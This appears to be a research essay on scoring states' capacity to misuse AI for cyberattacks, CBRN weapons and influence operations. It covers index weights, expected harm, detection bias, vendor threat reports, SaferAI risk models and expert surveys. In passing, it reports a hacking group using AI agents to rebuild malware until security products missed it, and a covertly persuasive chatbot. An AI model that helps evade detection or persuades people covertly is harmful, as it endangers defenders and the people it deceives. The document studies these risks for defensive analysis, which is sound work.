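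Two indexes can rank countries in the same order but show different gaps between them. Stanford's index gave China 36.95 and the United States 78.6, so China had 47 percent of the American score. An index from a Chinese state research institute gave China 60.49 and the United States 78.44, which puts China at 77 percent, according to 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*. An analyst who uses either index's totals as the AI part of a misuse score also builds that index's gap between the two countries into the score.

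Index builders increasingly test their own weights. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) has three main parts, weighted 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Its audit found that using equal weights or a geometric mean would change the results mainly for a few countries, particularly in the middle of the ranking. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores how prepared countries are for the possibility of conscious AI, looks much more stable, with a correlation of 0.995 between its original ranking and one using equal weights (1 would mean an identical order). However, equal weighting was a small change, since it only reduced the two heaviest categories from 20 percent each to 16.7 percent. A more extreme set of weights still gave a correlation of 0.957 but moved ten jurisdictions into a different tier.

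An overall correlation can therefore hide the changes that readers care about. For a misuse score, it would be more useful to publish the weight at which two countries with adjacent ranks swap places, like the 3/7 in the example. If the score is a weighted sum, a reader who is confident that AI deserves a weight between 0.5 and 0.6 can then accept the order, but a reader who would accept anything from 0.3 to 0.6 should treat the two countries as tied.

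### Can the three threat vectors share one score?

If an analyst rescales each threat vector from 0 to 1 and averages them, the result does not reflect the difference in severity between routine hacking and a rare attack that could kill many thousands of people. The gap between the weakest and strongest states in influence operations then counts as much as the gap between the weakest and strongest in biological weapons, which few people would accept if they saw it stated explicitly.

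Estimating expected harm is more defensible. Gandhi and colleagues start from the common definition of risk as the likelihood of a hazard and the severity of its impact. Suppose a state's hackers carry out 200 successful intrusions a year, each doing $5 million of damage, for a total of $1 billion. The same state might also launch a biological attack that would do $1 trillion of damage. How the two compare in expected harm depends on how likely the biological attack is.

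| Yearly chance of a biological attack | Expected biological damage | Total with cyberattacks | Share from cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.1 billion | $1.1 billion | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $2 billion | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $11 billion | 9% |

These numbers are all invented, but they illustrate a real difficulty. No one has enough evidence to choose confidently among the three probabilities, and the choice changes the total tenfold. Even years of careful work on counting intrusions would barely change the bottom row.

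Influence operations are even harder to include, because researchers measure them in readers reached or opinions changed, and neither has an agreed dollar value. Expected damage also treats a steady loss of $1 billion a year as equal to a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $1 trillion. Many governments would pay more to avoid the second, since a society that can absorb regular losses may not recover from a catastrophe.

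How much more to pay is a political question. The OECD argues similarly that in indices of sustainable development, specialists can weight the indicators within the environmental part, but ordinary voters should decide how much the environment counts relative to the economy. Biologists and hackers can likewise weight the capacities within their own fields, but they have no special authority to decide how many intrusions are as bad as an epidemic.

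The formula for combining threat vectors has to differ from the one for combining capacities. An operation within one vector needs several capacities at once, so a shortage of any one can be a bottleneck, but a state can do serious harm with one vector alone. If one state scores 0.9 for cyberattacks, 0.1 for CBRN weapons and 0.2 for influence operations, and another scores 0.4 for all three, both average 0.4. A geometric mean gives the first state only 0.26, even though its low CBRN score doesn't make its cyberattacks less dangerous. A sum of expected harms makes sense for combining vectors, and so does the highest of the three scores for a planner who cares about the worst a state can do.

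Averaging the scores for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and influence operations would also inflate the importance of AI. If trained operators have a weight of 0.6 in the cyber score and none in the other two, their weight in the average is 0.2. If AI has a weight of 0.2 in all three scores, its weight in the average is also 0.2. AI would then count as much as operators, even though it has only a third of their weight in the cyber score, the only one that includes both. The average would seem to confirm that AI is what makes states dangerous, but AI's weight matches that of operators because AI is the one capacity that all three scores share.

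No published index appears to calculate a total score for state misuse of AI. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts country indices into those that measure AI development and adoption and those that measure AI governance and ethics, with a few that do both. Misuse by states fits neither group. The National Cyber Power Index covers hacking and information control but not CBRN weapons. The framework by Gandhi and colleagues comes closest because it includes cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, but it looks at the defending society and leaves out influence operations.

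An official who has to divide one budget among all three threats will compare them anyway. The comparison is easier to challenge if the analyst publishes three separate scores and states in a plain sentence how one threat is weighed against another, such as "200 intrusions a year count as much as a 1 in 1,000 chance of a biological attack". Readers who disagree can then substitute their own figure, much as users can customise Stanford HAI's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (2025) instead of accepting one fixed ranking.

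## How can anyone check whether the weights are right?

Analysts could in principle test a weight against what states do. For example, if trained operators matter twice as much as computing power, states with many operators should break into more networks than states with many chips. But no such test of AI misuse appears to exist, and for most of the weights nobody has the data to run one.

### What a test would need

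Testing the weights requires a measurable outcome, such as the number of networks a state's hackers entered in a year, and enough cases to tell a pattern from luck. Analysts must also have recorded each state's capacities before the outcome, because those who score a state after a spectacular attack tend to find capacities that explain it.

The small number of states makes it hard to check weights against outcomes. The National Cyber Power Index has 29 indicators and covers 30 states. An analyst who fitted a separate weight to each indicator, plus a constant, would have 30 adjustable numbers for 30 states and could reproduce almost any set of outcomes exactly, including random ones. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases per weight, which would allow only three weights. Adding more years of data helps less than might be expected, because a country's capacities barely change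 from one year to the next.

Analysts also need countries that are strong in one capacity and weak in another. Rich countries tend to have both computing power and AI researchers, so analysts can't tell from them which of the two matters more. North Korea has practised hackers but little computing power, which makes it more informative than another rich country would be, though few states are so uneven.

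Even a good record of outcomes would reflect a state's intent and its targets' weak points as well as its capability. A capable state may choose not to attack, and a strong attacker may fail against a strong defence. Uplift from AI is harder still to measure, because nobody can observe the same state without AI. The researchers who studied the Russian site DC Weekly came close because they could date its switch to AI, but there is rarely such a clear date for hacking groups.

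| Threat vector | Cases | Outcome | Capacities recorded beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Many, but few with documented AI use | Break-ins and some losses; successful spying mostly stays secret | Indices from 2020 and 2022, without AI indicators |
| CBRN weapons | Very few, and none publicly tied to AI | A nuclear test is obvious, a hidden programme is not | Nuclear datasets that end in 2002 and 2012; little on chemical and biological weapons |
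| Influence operations | Many exposed campaigns | Reach, but rarely changes of opinion | Oxford's tiers for 2020, which stress staff and budget |

For biological weapons, the lack of attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. But the limit is very loose. If the yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological attack by a state were 1 in 100, the chance of four years without one (roughly the time since ChatGPT came out) would be 96 percent. If it were 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 99.96 percent. Four years without an attack are strong evidence only against a yearly chance above about 50 percent, so they can't help analysts choose between the probabilities they argue about.

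Nuclear history allows a little more. Hymans's 17 weapons projects are enough to say something about management and money, though nothing about AI.

The effects of influence operations are hard to measure. The eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot found an effect of about 1 percentage point. A researcher would need about 39,000 people in each of two ordinary opinion polls to detect a shift of that size reliably, and still couldn't separate the operation's effect from that of everything else in the news. AI companies have a similar problem when they test their own models. Anthropic runs its influence-campaign test against a simulation instead of real people. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored so high that the test probably can no longer measure differences between better models.

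### Why careful states look weaker

The weights for cyberattacks come closest to being testable, but the public record contains only attacks that someone detected, traced to a state and chose to publish. Suppose a careful state carries out 200 operations in a year. Defenders detect 10 percent of them and trace half of those, so 10 become public. A careless state carries out 40 operations. Defenders detect 60 percent of them and trace 80 percent of those, so about 19 become public. An analyst who weighted states by public incidents would give the careless state nearly twice the weight of the careful one, even though it carried out a fifth as many operations.

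AI can make this bias worse. The Russian group GTG-20006 used AI agents to rebuild its malware until security products no longer detected it. If that works, the better a state uses AI, the fewer known incidents it will have, and an analyst who fits weights to incident counts could conclude that AI makes a state less dangerous. Crude attack frameworks that leave obvious traces would cause the opposite error.

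Public data also leave out many failed attacks, which makes the weights harder to check. Murray and colleagues wanted success rates for each step of an attack, broken down by type of attacker and defender, but found that such figures are rare. Attackers mostly publicise their successes, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Some private companies hold better data. One research team drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI from the records of Google's threat analysts and its subsidiary Mandiant, but outsiders can't use those records to test a country score.

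AI companies see prompts as well as results, which is a real advantage, but only from their own users.

### Why Iran's heavy use of Gemini did not make it the strongest

An early attempt to describe state use of AI shows that usage data can mislead. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) examined how government-backed groups used the Gemini web application. Iranian groups were the heaviest users among state hackers and accounted for three quarters of all use by influence operators. Google saw only limited use by Russian hackers, mostly for coding tasks such as rewriting public malware in another programming language.

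An analyst who treated use as capacity would have ranked Iran above China and far above Russia. US intelligence agencies rank them the other way round, as the IISS did in 2021. Twenty months after Google's report, Anthropic described GTG-20006's highly automated campaign, but Google had changed its picture of Russia well before that. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted Russian groups among those for which language models had become essential tools by late 2025. Russia's underlying capacities can hardly have changed that much in a year.

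The Russian figure may be low because Russian hackers preferred other models, hid their accounts better or saw less need for help. Google could count only groups it already tracked, so any unknown groups were missing from their country's total. One busy group could also raise a country's total a lot. More than ten Iranian groups used Gemini, but APT42 alone accounted for over 30 percent of the Iranian hackers' use.

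Heavy use of AI may even be a sign of weakness. APT42 asked Gemini to put text into fluent English and to explain American aerospace systems. A spy service with plenty of linguists and engineers has less need for this help.

Iran, China, North Korea and Russia dominate these reports. Google found that hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, and it gave detailed accounts of these four. Microsoft and OpenAI had described the same four using ChatGPT a year earlier, according to SC Media. The four are very active, but American companies may also look hardest for activity by the countries their government worries about most.

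Usage data are decent evidence of which tasks, and therefore which staff, AI was starting to replace, but a very poor guide to which state was strongest. Google compared the Chinese groups' requests to those of an IT administrator trying to automate routine work, and state hackers in general asked mainly about flaws that were already public.

### SaferAI's alternative to fixed weights

Risk models don't use fixed weights. The cyber models that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 calculate AI's contribution from how much it changes each of four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. The research organisation SaferAI led the work.

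The researchers compare the factors by taking the logarithm of each one's increase, since logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If AI multiplies attempts by 1.5 and the chance of success by 1.6, expected damage rises by a factor of 2.4. Attempts account for 46 percent of that uplift (log 1.5 / log 2.4) and success for 54 percent. These shares work like weights, except that the analyst calculates them at the end rather than choosing them beforehand.

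No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attackers might matter most in one and hardly at all in another. If that is right, any fixed set of weights for cyberattacks will be wrong for some kinds of attack.

The scenarios use RAND's levels of operational capacity, from amateurs (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5). The table shows the estimated effect of the best AI of October 2025, compared with little or no AI.

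| Level | Scenario | Chance of success | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing to divert a company's payments | Rose | Rose most |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords | No gain | Rose |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell | Rose | Rose |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Rose | Rose |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small company | Rose | Rose |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Rose | Fell |
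| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Rose | Rose |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Rose | Rose |
| OC5 | Espionage | No gain | Fell |

The table can't isolate the effect of attacker skill because the scenarios also differ in target and method. The top and bottom rows seem to support the view that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong attackers, but the levels in between follow no clear order. Two pairs of scenarios allow a fairer comparison because only the size of the target changes. In the ransomware pair, AI helped attackers much more against small companies. In the sabotage pair, it attracted more new attackers to large sites but led to more additional successes against small ones.

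Only the bottom three rows describe state-level operations, and the estimates of AI's effect in all three came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 answering as five security specialists. One human specialist looked for implausible results. The human panel covered only ransomware against a small company.

The fall in espionage damage shows how much the method can matter. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would cause friction and sometimes mislead its users, which is plausible. But their narrow ranges also pulled the averages down. For quantities such as damage, the researchers calculate the average as

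average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose that without AI the most likely damage is $10 million, in a range from $1 million to $100 million. The average is $23.5 million. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely damage to $12 million but gives a range of only $6 million to $20 million, the average falls to $12.3 million. The expert believes that AI makes a typical attack worse, and the model reports that it nearly halves the damage.

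### Where the experts disagreed

Murray and colleagues approached 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine estimated each factor for AI systems of increasing ability, discussed their reasons and then estimated again. They roughly agreed on probabilities, such as the chance of getting past a company's first defences. They disagreed far more about quantities (the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage), and the gap widened as the hypothetical AI improved. Part of the reason is that these quantities, unlike probabilities, aren't capped at 1.

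The simulated experts showed the same split. Their probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Because the quantities are multiplied together, the total would be too low by a factor of about 37 if all three were 70 percent too low. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

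The human experts also made mistakes. One estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave suitably wide ranges, but others who were just as far from it sounded sure.

The experts agreed most about whether an attack works, which depends on skill and tools, and least about how many attacks there will be and what each will cost. This is a problem for country scores, because a defence planner needs the last two estimates to compare states.

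### Models have outgrown the tests

Each estimate in SaferAI's models depends on how well an AI system does on one of two benchmarks (standard tests). The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, for steps that involve cryptography or creative use of tools. For breaking into working systems, they used *BountyBench* (2025), which contains real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive staff, which several scenarios depend on.

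The researchers modelled two levels of AI capability. The lower level was the best AI available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent of the Cybench tasks and the best system found 12.5 percent of the BountyBench flaws. The upper level was a hypothetical AI that could reliably complete every task in both tests. They estimated much higher damage at the upper level.

AI systems soon reached that upper level. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench puzzles Anthropic gave it, in each of ten attempts, and the company no longer considers the benchmark informative enough. In July, *Antiproof* (2026) described a system that detected 44 of 46 BountyBench flaws. The two BountyBench results aren't strictly comparable, because the later test counted a report that matched the known flaw, whereas the original required an agent to trigger it. Some of the flaws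 may also have been in the model's training data. Still, the jump is far too large for scoring differences alone to explain.

SaferAI's method cannot register further progress once a model gets full marks, because there is no harder task on which to base an estimate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar on several benchmarks that both had nearly completed, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. An analyst who used those benchmarks to score countries' access to AI would have given similar marks to a country with Mythos Preview and a country with GPT-5.5.

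### What 272 experts can say about states

In a much larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts directly about harm instead of using benchmarks. They questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. It was a Delphi study, so after each round the experts saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

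For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21 percent if governments and companies carry on as they are, and at 12 percent with practical, cost-effective precautions. Of the experts, 26.8 percent named this risk among their three greatest concerns, more than named any other, and 22.1 percent named disinformation and influence.

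These answers support treating state misuse as serious, but they show almost nothing about which states or capacities matter. The study scored no countries, and "weapons and cyberattacks" combines national weapons programmes with individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools. It also combines two of the three threat vectors, so someone who expects expensive hacking and someone who expects an epidemic could both answer 21 percent. Hacking alone could plausibly meet the $100 billion threshold, since some estimates already put the yearly cost of cybercrime in the hundreds of billions.

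The panel may also have been more worried than experts in general. Some members nominated themselves, and only 20 percent of those invited directly or through colleagues took part. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities of catastrophe by 2030, from 0.01 to 0.35 percent, though one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million.

Unlike most judgements about AI risk, these cover a fixed period, which ends in late 2030. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and the other six more than 5 percent, which adds up to at least 2.1 expected catastrophes. If the risks were independent, the chance of no catastrophe would be at most 11 percent. They are probably linked, which would make that chance higher. Even so, five years with no catastrophe and no major new precautions would suggest that the panel was too pessimistic,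 though it would not show whether the panel was wrong about states.

### What past forecasts and later incidents can test

A forecast can help check the weights only if events could show it to be wrong. In January 2025, Google's analysts thought current models were unlikely to give attackers "breakthrough capabilities". People could still argue about whether they were right, because nobody defined a breakthrough. The NCSC graded each stage of an attack separately, which made its forecast easier to check and revealed its mistake about lateral movement.

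Numerical forecasts are even easier to check. In November 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling about every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold rise in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even that faster rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The institute learned within months that its first estimate was too slow. But it was forecasting what models can do, which is only part of what determines what a state can do with them.

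In their method paper, Murray and colleagues propose a similar check for damage. If a model predicts that yearly losses will rise tenfold and they stay flat, reviewers know that something is wrong, but the cause is harder to find. SaferAI's models assume that every attacker has full access to the AI and that defenders don't improve, so flat losses could mean that safeguards worked, that defenders improved or that the estimates were too high.

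Single incidents can test narrower claims. The simulated experts expected that the number of attempts per attacker would never be the main source of change, because police attention and a shortage of servers would limit it. But the Chinese group Vapor Panda's list of targets grew after it started using AI. One group isn't enough to disprove the estimate, but it is evidence against it for espionage.

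Weights fitted to known incidents can also go out of date quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that when Google published its findings in January 2025, state hackers were not using AI to discover new software flaws, or zero-days. An analyst who fitted weights to the cases known then would have given AI's ability to find zero-days a weight of zero. By September 2026, cases such as GTG-10007's had made that weight look wrong.

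Older country scores can be roughly tested against later reports of AI-assisted hacking. In the Belfer researchers' second index, which predates ChatGPT, the four countries that dominate those reports, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, ranked 2nd, 3rd, 10th and 14th out of 30. Their average rank of 7.25 is well above the middle of the table, but this is weak evidence for the index. States already scored higher for attacks that investigators had traced to them, and the same investigators, or similar ones, supply the later reports, so the result mostly shows that states caught before 2022 were caught again. The United States ranked first but hardly appears in the reports.

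The number of cases a fairer test needs depends on how much the analysts' forecasts differ. Suppose one analyst stresses operators and another stresses computing power. For each pair of states, the first gives a 70 percent chance that the state with more operators will break into more networks, and the second gives 30 percent. If the first is right, it takes about nine independent cases on average before the evidence favours that view by 20 to 1. If their weights are closer and they give 55 and 45 percent, it takes about 150.

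If someone corrected the cyber record for detection and attribution, it might reveal a badly wrong weight. But about 30 states are too few to show whether operators should count for 30 or 35 percent of a score. For biological weapons, everyone hopes to see far fewer than nine cases, which may leave too little data for a similar check.
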